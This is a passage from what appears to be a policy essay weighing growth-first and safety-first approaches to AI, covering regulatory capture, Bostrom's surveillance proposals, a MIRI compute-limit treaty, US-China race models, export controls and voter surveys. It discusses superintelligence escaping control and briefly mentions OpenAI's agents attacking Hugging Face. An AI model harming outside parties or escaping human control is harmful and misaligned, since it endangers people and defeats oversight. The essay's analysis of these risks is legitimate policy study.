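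But some emergency powers do end. The US government dropped almost all rationing and price controls within about two years of the end of the Second World War. Refusing to act early may also lead to harsher powers later. McGuire warns that the longer politicians put off serious rules, the more likely they are to write them hastily in a crisis, and that such rules could fail to protect people while badly damaging American competitiveness. So people who fear emergency powers have a reason to want modest, well-drafted laws before an emergency.

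### Are the warnings a bid for favorable rules?

Vance and Sacks suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because they want regulation that keeps out competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. The economist Bruce Yandle described a subtle form of it in 1983. American Baptists sincerely campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they made money when their legal competitors couldn't sell.

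The example of the two companies shows why the charge is hard to test. A law that forced both to run the tests would raise each one's expected profit from $45 billion to $50 billion. A sincere company and a cynical one would both ask for that law, so telling them apart requires finding behavior that only one motive would produce.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a February 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He helped to found OpenAI ten months later, so he had no AI company to protect when he wrote the post. That is some evidence that he was sincere, though a sincere belief could still be useful to his business in 2026.

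The content of the proposed rules is more revealing about a company's motives. A company seeking regulatory capture should want expensive paperwork, exemptions for its existing models and restrictions on free alternatives, while one that fears AI should accept rules that burden it more than its rivals. Amodei's speed limits appear to fit the second description, since they would restrict the leaders most. But if every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its place near the front. Supporting a limit on only the most capable models, which would let other companies catch up, would be much better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity.

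On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. More than 100 companies signed it, and Mueller remarks that Anthropic was "conspicuously absent". This popular piece of evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic was protecting its profits or worried about safety. Either motive would have kept it from signing, because open-weight models undercut its prices and nobody can recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it sells chips to the people who run those models.

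In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". OpenAI should have kept asking for licenses if it hoped to use them against its competitors or if it was acting on its stated fears. The simplest explanation is that it adapts its message to whoever holds power in Washington.

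The best evidence of people's motives is probably what they are willing to give up. Two days after Huang's letter, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable. The mandatory order in June applied to Anthropic's own models, so if the company had planned to capture the regulator, it had not succeeded by then.

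Regulatory capture cannot explain all the concern about AI catastrophe. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Scher and his co-authors work at MIRI, and their draft treaty would forbid Anthropic from training its next model. A proven case of capture would be a reason to rewrite the rule, but it would not be evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Would prevention need a global police state?

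Growth-first advocates also object that a government able to prevent every catastrophe would itself be a catastrophe. Much of this argument goes back to Bostrom, who made the case for such a government in more detail than its opponents have.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His hypothetical example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably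 solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy everything. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, general protection requires far more effective policing, far stronger global governance, or both. He imagines policing through a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck that films and records them all day while AI looks for suspicious behavior. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He also warns against waiting until the danger is obvious, because nobody could build such a system in the days or hours that a black ball might allow.

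Bostrom leaves open whether his remedies are desirable overall, although readers often think he recommends them. He thinks nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he also lists the remedies' dangers. Despots could use the cameras to crush rebellion, and he calls a surveillance system that stays on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try a better one.

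The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks these dangers decide the matter. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he drew on the biblical figure of the Antichrist, a final tyrant who promises "peace and safety". Older novels about the Antichrist never explained convincingly why people would submit to him. Thiel's answer is that the Antichrist would talk about Armageddon all the time, and frightened people would accept a single world state as their only alternative to destruction. Nothing outside that state could check it, and Thiel compared it to East Germany with no escape. He added that it would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a dangerous AI. *EA as Antichrist*, a summary of Thiel's views posted on an effective altruism forum, begins a secular version of the argument by observing that totalitarian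 governments often rise by promising protection from a greater threat.

Thiel does not deny that AI is dangerous. He says people should worry about both Armageddon and a world state, but more about the world state because nobody else does. Neglect is a reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. This danger is also less neglected than he claims, since Bostrom lists most of the same problems.

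The comparison with East Germany also depends on what prevention would require. Bostrom designed his panopticon for weapons that anyone could make at home. Frontier AI takes thousands of expensive chips, so inspectors can watch the chips instead of the people. The MIRI treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect ordinary people.

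A treaty would become harder to enforce over time, because better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without supervision. Eventually a home computer would be enough. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research as well, and to use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. They say that monitoring home computers might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. A working treaty would therefore not involve the monitoring of keystrokes that Thiel describes, though governments might try it if the research continued anyway.

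Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a controllable superintelligence might give perhaps one to ten people unrivaled economic and military power. That is a strong argument to people who expect superintelligence soon. People who think it is decades away would see governments gaining real surveillance powers to guard against a hypothetical threat.

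Yudkowsky accepts that his treaty rests on force, up to an airstrike on a rogue data center if diplomacy fails. He argues that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict it and avoid it. His model is the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. That effort involved inspections and threats without creating a world state, and it only partly worked, since nine countries now have nuclear weapons. A ban that has to succeed everywhere would probably need more intrusive enforcement.

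The economist Robin Hanson objects to reasoning from the worst case. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), his reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper of the same name, he cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". He had seen no data showing that small groups were becoming steadily more destructive, and he wanted Bostrom to look as hard for new dangers of government as for new benefits. Tabarrok (2022) goes further in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, arguing that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk. In reply to a critic, he added that a gradual approach is no safeguard, because governments rarely give back powers of surveillance and enforcement.

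By Bostrom's definition, a permanent global tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe because it would cut off most of humanity's potential. The risks of tyranny and extinction can therefore be weighed against each other. If such a tyranny were half as bad as extinction, a treaty that lowered the chance of extinction by eight percentage points would be worth having as long as it raised the chance of tyranny by less than sixteen. Nobody has good estimates of how much a treaty would change either risk, but Thiel and Yudkowsky disagree more about these quantities than about the value of freedom.

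Mass surveillance may also arrive without a treaty. McGuire points out that the American government can already buy people's locations, purchases and browsing histories from data brokers without a warrant, and that AI now makes all this data cheap to analyze. Anyone who opposes mass surveillance should want limits on that too.

Thiel's critics question his motives much as Sacks questions Amodei's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, calls his theory suspiciously convenient, since his Antichrist resembles everyone who might regulate his investments. But Lichtenberg also thinks Thiel may well be sincere. Lichtenberg's better objection is that treating people who want to regulate AI as the Antichrist's unwitting soldiers makes it impossible to discuss with them whether a particular rule is good. This objection fits Thiel's interviews better than his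 latest essay with Sam Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist* in First Things, which concerns Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI only in a list of things that frighten the young. In one interview, quoted in the blog post *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Thiel said the Antichrist would talk about existential risk "nonstop" and say "this is what you need to regulate".

### The active state behind growth-first policy

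Growth-first politicians need government for a great deal, although they often describe their policy as getting it out of the way. Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up permits for large data centers and offer federal land for them. In 2022 Congress had set aside $39 billion for chip factories, and in August 2025 the government turned part of its support for Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. The March 2026 White House framework focused on preemption, the use of federal law to override state laws, which would move power from the states to Washington.

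Energy policy offers an example of Higgs's argument. In May 2025 the Department of Energy used emergency powers to keep a coal plant in Michigan open after its planned closing date. Such an order can last only 90 days, but the department has renewed it repeatedly.

Anyone who thinks officials know too little and are too easily captured to regulate AI should expect them to be bad at industrial policy as well. To set subsidies and tariffs, officials have to guess which companies and technologies deserve help, and firms have good reason to lobby them. Tariffs on steel and copper also raise the cost of the data centers that the same government wants to build. Supporters can fairly say that leasing land takes less knowledge than judging whether a model is safe.

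Mueller is one of the few writers to apply this distrust consistently. He rejects two "competing narratives", one about an uncontrollable superintelligence and the other about a national race. In his view, the first leads to government control over the release of models, and the second leads to subsidies, tariffs and attempts to handicap China, as though countries were competing instead of companies. He argues that the Trump administration tried to act on both at once in June 2026. In its order, the administration praised American industry for escaping burdensome regulation and then set up government review of new models. Critics complained that the review had no written standards and no appeals, and that refusing it would be too risky for any large company.

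Mueller prefers to let markets determine how AI spreads. Chips, data and cloud services already cross borders, users choose freely between American and Chinese models, and companies that spend too much will lose money. He concludes that governing AI is "just like Internet governance".

Mueller is right that the race has become an excuse for state power, but his alternative does not deal with externalities. Falling revenue will discipline a company that sells useless models, but not one whose models harm people who aren't its customers, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. His evidence that forecasters exaggerated job losses also has little bearing on the risk of a takeover. He calls it incoherent to seek a slowdown with China while denying it advanced chips, but the United States negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union while restricting exports to it.

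### Is growth itself the problem?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) objects to the AI race from a "post-growth" position, which holds that rich countries should stop treating GDP as a goal and aim for enough for everyone within environmental limits. AI researchers try to align models with human values, but the paper argues that companies build those models in an economy that is itself out of line with human values, because it rewards profit, speed and market share.

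They therefore propose that governments cap the energy or computing power that AI may use, and treat AI as a global commons. Companies such as OpenAI and Google would turn their AI labs into nonprofits with collective ownership, or states would take over development through an international laboratory like CERN. Developers would favor tools that help people with particular tasks over agents that act for them, and would design AI to "satisfice", which means reaching an adequate level on several goals without maximizing any one of them.

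Post-growth economists believe that extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met, which resembles the ceiling on utility in Jones's model. Their account of competition is sound, as the two-company example shows.

Other steps in the argument are weaker. O'Neill and colleagues warn that developing advanced AI in a growth economy would train it to pursue endless growth, but a company can seek profits without giving its models the same goal. Satisficing, or giving an AI a modest target, may not help much either. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that such an AI could still seize resources to make certain of reaching its target. Nonprofit labs under rival governments could also still race. The Soviet Union built the world's largest biological weapons program without having shareholders.

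Thiel predicts the opposite about a world without growth. He thinks people would fight over the existing wealth and politics would turn autocratic. Japan is some evidence against him, since its economy has grown very slowly since the early 1990s and it remains a stable democracy. But Japan was already rich and could trade with growing economies.

O'Neill and colleagues address Hayek's objection that planners cannot gather enough knowledge to run an economy. They suggest that human-level AI might remove the limit on computation. Their remedy for dangerous AI would then work best with the help of the technology they fear. Computation was also only part of Hayek's point, because much of what people know about their work and wants never reaches a computer.

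### How well left and right predict a framing

Trust in governments to restrain AI well and trust in markets to contain its harms separate these positions better than party labels do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expects enormous gains from AI, but O'Neill and colleagues quote him as calling it "insane" to let a start-up build superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican and a national conservative, co-sponsored a 2025 bill that would make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, fears both extinction and central control, and wants people to build defensive technology that no single authority runs. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Yudkowsky on a blog in 2016, found hostile AI no scarier than the hostile governments that already exist.

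| | Trusts markets to contain most harms | Does not trust markets to contain them |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts governments to restrain AI** | McGuire: state testing, with private companies and a state-protected American lead | Yudkowsky, a libertarian who makes an exception for extinction; Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist; Hawley, a national conservative; Aschenbrenner, who wants the state to lead; O'Neill and colleagues |
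| **Does not trust governments to restrain AI** | Thierer, Andreessen, Mueller and Caplan | Thiel, who fears a world state more than AI; Buterin; Gebru's DAIR, which trusts affected communities |

Some of these placements are rough. Yudkowsky trusts governments with one law and little else, and McGuire wants testing because he doesn't think voluntary restraint will last. The examples show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

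Whether someone is on the left or the right is a poor guide to what they assume about governments and markets. Sanders has called for a halt to new data centers until there are strong regulations, which puts him closer to Hawley than to many Democrats. Thiel and Hawley are both prominent on the American right and want opposite things from the state. Some conservatives also defend big government. In the Hoover interview, Thiel's host cites the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who would accept government on a continental scale if it rested on Christian ethics, a view Thiel does not share.

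Political ideology is a better guide to what people would do about a harm they already believe in than to whether they believe in it. The left tends to blame corporate power and to propose taxes, job guarantees or public ownership. The right more often blames officials and international bodies, or worries about what AI will do to families and faith. But neither tradition has a settled view on whether a superintelligence would escape control. A libertarian who becomes convinced that it would can end up demanding a treaty, while a socialist who thinks the idea is marketing will campaign about wages instead.

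*Liberty by Design*, a book-length argument for stronger checks on governments that use AI, warns that AI policy has rapidly become "politically coded" and that adopting all of either side's positions would probably end in disaster. If voters and politicians start taking their opinions on AI from their party, left and right will predict those opinions much better, whatever the quality of the arguments. That had not fully happened in the summer of 2026, since the administration that imposed mandatory federal controls on two of Anthropic's models was Republican and had been elected on a promise of less regulation.

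## How rivalry with China changes the argument

Growth-first advocates build their most persuasive argument against regulation on the fact that American law cannot restrain Chinese companies. The planner in Jones's model can avoid the danger by giving up some growth. If China will build the same technology anyway, Americans don't have that option, because they would lose the growth and military strength and still face the danger from China's AI. This turns the argument for growth into one about security, which can persuade people who care little about GDP. It is also one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a complete halt.

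The argument needs five claims to be true:

1. China will build very powerful AI even if the United States slows down.
2. The country that gets there first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. Neither country can check whether the other is keeping to an agreed limit.
4. Going faster keeps the United States ahead.
5. The winner will be able to control what it has built.

Politicians who use the argument talk mostly about China's ambitions and the benefits of winning. They say much less about control of the finished system, although the conclusion depends on it just as much.

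### A game with two countries

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to restrain their AI companies or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the United States, and China's payoffs mirror them.

| American payoff | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 4 | 1 |

The game works like the earlier one between two AI companies. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

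An unsafe AI may be fatal to the country that wins with it, which could lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. In that case, if China restrains, the United States does better by restraining too. If China races, racing is still better than being left behind. Each country should therefore restrain if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, which makes mutual restraint stable between countries that trust each other.

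The risk that the winner's AI destroys the winner can justify lowering the value of winning alone from 4 to 2. If this happens with probability r, and destruction counts as 0, then winning alone is worth 4(1 − r), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once r is above 25%. If destruction counts as −10, r only has to be above about 7%. Growth-first advocates put the value of winning alone near 4 and existential-risk advocates put it at 2 or below, so the two groups can recommend opposite policies even if they agree about everything else in the table.

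An AI that could give one country permanent supremacy would be valuable to build first, but building it would also tend to be dangerous, because it would be far more capable than the people trying to control it. A more ordinary AI would be safer, but a short lead in it would be worth less. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and this did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. AI may differ if the leading country can use it to speed up the next round of research, but Amodei wants to limit that process.

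Both governments have to accept the lower value for winning alone. If Beijing still thinks it is worth 4, it will race, and Washington should then race too. American researchers who find good evidence that a model could escape control therefore have a reason to share that evidence with their Chinese rivals.

Inspections can support an agreement even if winning is perfectly safe. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, and the other country then starts racing too, so that both get 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3q on average, which is less than 3 if inspectors catch more than a third of cheats. Inspections also protect the honest country from being left with nothing. If inspectors catch two-thirds of cheats, a country needs to be only 25% confident that the other will restrain itself, compared with 50% in the version where winning is dangerous and there are no inspections.

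Each side could partly check the other's compliance with a treaty without its help, since outsiders can evidently find a large data center and roughly estimate its computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Satellite images do not show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so a treaty would still need inspectors on site or monitoring devices on the chips.

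The United States and China have little experience verifying agreements on AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they created no way to check whether either country complies.

### Why a close race is dangerous

The simple game treats racing as a yes-or-no choice, but companies and governments can also race more or less carefully. *Racing to the Precipice*, the 2013 technical report behind Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 article, lets each team choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

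Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, which is roughly the attitude of an American who thinks China winning would be as bad as AI going wrong.

If all the teams know each other's abilities, the size of the lead determines how careful the leader can be. A team that is behind by Δ can overtake only by setting its own safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile when the leader's safety level is

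s = Δ/e

or lower, so the leader chooses exactly that level (or full safety, if the lead is larger than e). A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 30% if enmity is 1, and 60% if enmity is 0.5.

The report's formulas give the following risks for two teams, assuming that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in ability.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's ability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's ability |
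|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

Knowing each other's abilities raises the risk here because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. When abilities are known and there is full enmity between teams, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster to 83%.

These results are a weaker argument against inspections than they may seem. In the model, information about ability increases the danger, whereas inspectors mainly report whether a country is keeping to a limit. The teams in the model also cannot make a binding agreement, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could try one. But an inspector who visits a data center would also learn something about ability, so a treaty would have to reduce the incentive to race by more than this knowledge increased it.

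### How far behind is China?

Horinger, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has only about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. Two data centers are not enough to compare the countries, but chip production shows a similar gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. China's advantage is electricity. It is quickly building power plants, which Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, think could help it narrow the gap.

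The gap between models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of today's best open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, so the estimate depends partly on its date. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

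Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers cannot train their models to pass the private tests, so these are probably the better guide to general ability.

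China can therefore build models close to the frontier, but it is not clear that it could do so "anyway", because its companies have relied on American technology. According to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summarizing reporting by The Information, Moonshot AI got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centers outside China and depended on them to train Kimi K3.

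Chinese companies have also used distillation, training their models on the answers of stronger American ones. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused them of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

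The next day, the Associated Press (2026) reported, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if it suppressed Chinese companies on this pretext. The ministry said distillation is common practice, including in the United States. This is true of distillation in general, but the American complaint was about disguised access that broke the companies' terms of use.

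Neither government has shown how much of China's progress comes from copying. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that Chinese companies are three to six months behind, and that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies blocked distillation completely. If that is right, copying matters a great deal, but Chinese companies would still be less than a year behind without it.

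### How to spend a lead

On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Bessent meant this as reassurance, but it also weakens the case for racing. A rival that can only copy will slow down when the leader does. If the leader speeds up, the rival gets better models to copy without paying for the safety work. An article in Just Security also makes this last point. It argues for government action against distillation because the copied abilities could reach China's military.

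Growth-first advocates can answer that Bessent exaggerated. Companies that learn from American models may later make their own discoveries, and DeepSeek has already published methods that American researchers found useful. If Chinese companies can advance independently, the United States has to worry about how long its lead would last if it slowed down.

Suppose American companies are three months ahead and cut their pace to half that of their Chinese rivals. They would lose half a month of their lead every month, so it would last six months. A nine-month lead would last a year and a half. A complete halt would use up the shorter lead in three months and the longer one in nine. These figures assume that China's pace stays the same, but it would fall if Chinese progress depended heavily on copying American companies.

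A large lead over China can support opposite policies. Amodei's side thinks it gives the United States time for testing without falling behind. Someone who expects the winner to gain a lasting advantage sees it as a reason to press on and win before China catches up. A small lead can also support either policy, since it makes slowing down riskier but makes the leader more likely to cut corners.

The two sides again disagree about what winning is worth. If the first superintelligence is likely to escape control, building it nine months before China is no achievement, and a nine-month lead is most valuable if it is used before anyone builds one. But if the first superintelligence is likely to obey its owners, each month of testing beyond what customers need gives China more time to catch up.

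### What China's government wants

Chinese policy combines state-led growth with a good deal of regulation. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Kyle Chan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, described in 2025 how the state supports the whole industry, from chips and electricity to applications, including through a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion).

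China regulated chatbots earlier than most countries. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules also require the output to uphold "core socialist values", so they are aimed at censorship at least as much as at preventing accidents.

Official concern has since widened. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities. An official safety framework published that September listed dangers including AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI. The framework is only guidance, whereas the rules on content are binding. China does not ignore AI safety, but it does not yet restrain its companies from building superintelligence.

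In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan found that Beijing tends to tighten control of AI when it feels confident about its economy and technology, and to loosen it when it feels behind. China may therefore be a worse partner for an agreement when it is desperate to catch up than when it feels secure.

China's official plans put more weight on using AI throughout the economy than on reaching superintelligence first. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's goal is human-level general AI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive laid out a path to superintelligence. American restraint alone would probably not stop these companies, but the Chinese government could. In 2021 it effectively shut down most of the country's for-profit school tutoring within months. The hard part of a treaty would be persuading China's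 leaders to want a limit and giving outsiders a way to confirm that they had imposed one.

### Why export controls appeal to both sides

Export controls let the United States slow its rival without slowing itself or having to trust anyone, so people can support them whether or not they favor racing. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Growth-first nationalists see the controls as a way to preserve the American lead, while people worried about extinction see them as a way to reduce the number of companies near the frontier and give the leaders time to be careful. Amodei has argued for the controls since at least January 2025.

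A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will provide China-based companies with computing power above a threshold. The threshold equals about 760 H100 chips, less than 1% of Horinger. Exporters also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

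Nvidia is the most powerful opponent. Its chief executive, Huang, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He fears that customers who cannot buy American chips will buy Huawei's, giving it money to improve them. In January, after Huang had lobbied for months, the Trump administration eased its licensing policy for the H200, a powerful but older chip. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

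AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing responded by restricting imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 of the chips were left in Hong Kong. In November Nvidia stopped the shipments without saying why. Beijing's restrictions are awkward for both sides of the argument, because selling chips may not keep China dependent on them in the way Huang hopes, and American controls are not the only limit on China's supply.

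American allies and other technology companies have also objected to the controls. Their protests helped persuade the Trump administration in May 2025 not to enforce a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing. Mueller, who rejects the idea of a national race, opposes the controls too.

Controls can make China more hostile as well as slower, which is a further problem for supporters worried about extinction. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety level depends on the size of the lead divided by the enmity between the teams. A policy that lengthened the lead by half but doubled the enmity would therefore make the leader a quarter less careful.

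## What voters think and how they respond to each framing

Surveys show that large majorities in most countries, and in both American parties, favor caution on AI. Those majorities shrink when pollsters mention what people would have to give up, and few of the people in them treat AI as one of their most important issues. Mandatory testing, limits on the speed of AI development and treaties would demand more sacrifice from ordinary Americans than export controls do, since voters might have to accept later cures or a smaller lead over China.

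### A choice between safety and innovation

It costs people nothing to tell a pollster that they want AI regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made them choose between policies instead. In December 2025 the two political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, using a method called a conjoint experiment. Each person saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side and picked one. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

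- The aim was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Each participant made nine of these choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The three features vary randomly, so researchers can separate their effects. Someone might pick a safety proposal only because a government would write it, but across thousands of choices, governments write safety proposals about as often as innovation ones.

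People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international to national rules, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong.

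| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Leans to safety, not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| Britain | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
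| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, but the two exceptions are the countries that would matter most to a treaty. Across all seven, the most popular combination was international safety rules written by governments. The least popular was national rules written by technology firms to promote innovation, which Lundgren and Tallberg compare to current American policy.

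Lundgren and Tallberg expected people on the left to prefer government rules more strongly, but found only a modest difference. They measured left-right ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. Ideology hardly affected which remedies ordinary people preferred, though it shapes the ones that politicians and writers propose. Beliefs about AI mattered much more. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, favored safety more strongly.

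Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite respondents' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, a large gap given that the average preference was 12 points. Most senior officials and legislators would count as elite by this definition, so they may underestimate how cautious their voters are. But elite respondents also preferred government rules more strongly, by 8.6 points, so they did not simply side with industry. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

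The experiment is stronger evidence that voters support safety rules in general than that they respond to the existential-risk framing. Participants could have taken "AI harms" in the workplace to mean unfair treatment by management software, and they did not have to choose between preventing extinction and preventing discrimination.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Gebru is one of many critics who think that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that made the same argument and called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

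*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted between February and June 2024 with about 10,800 people, most of them American. Participants read five news headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

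In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people who read headlines about AI catastrophe rated AI's capability to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not become consistently less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI slightly more capable of causing those too. The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

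Voters, then, do not seem to worry less about AI's other harms when they worry about extinction. But the critics are also concerned about legislators, journalists and charitable foundations, whose time and money are limited. A committee that spends its hearings on superintelligence has fewer left for biased hiring software, even if its members care about both. Five headlines also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim about public opinion, but they do not settle the claim about institutions.

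### Which messages make people act

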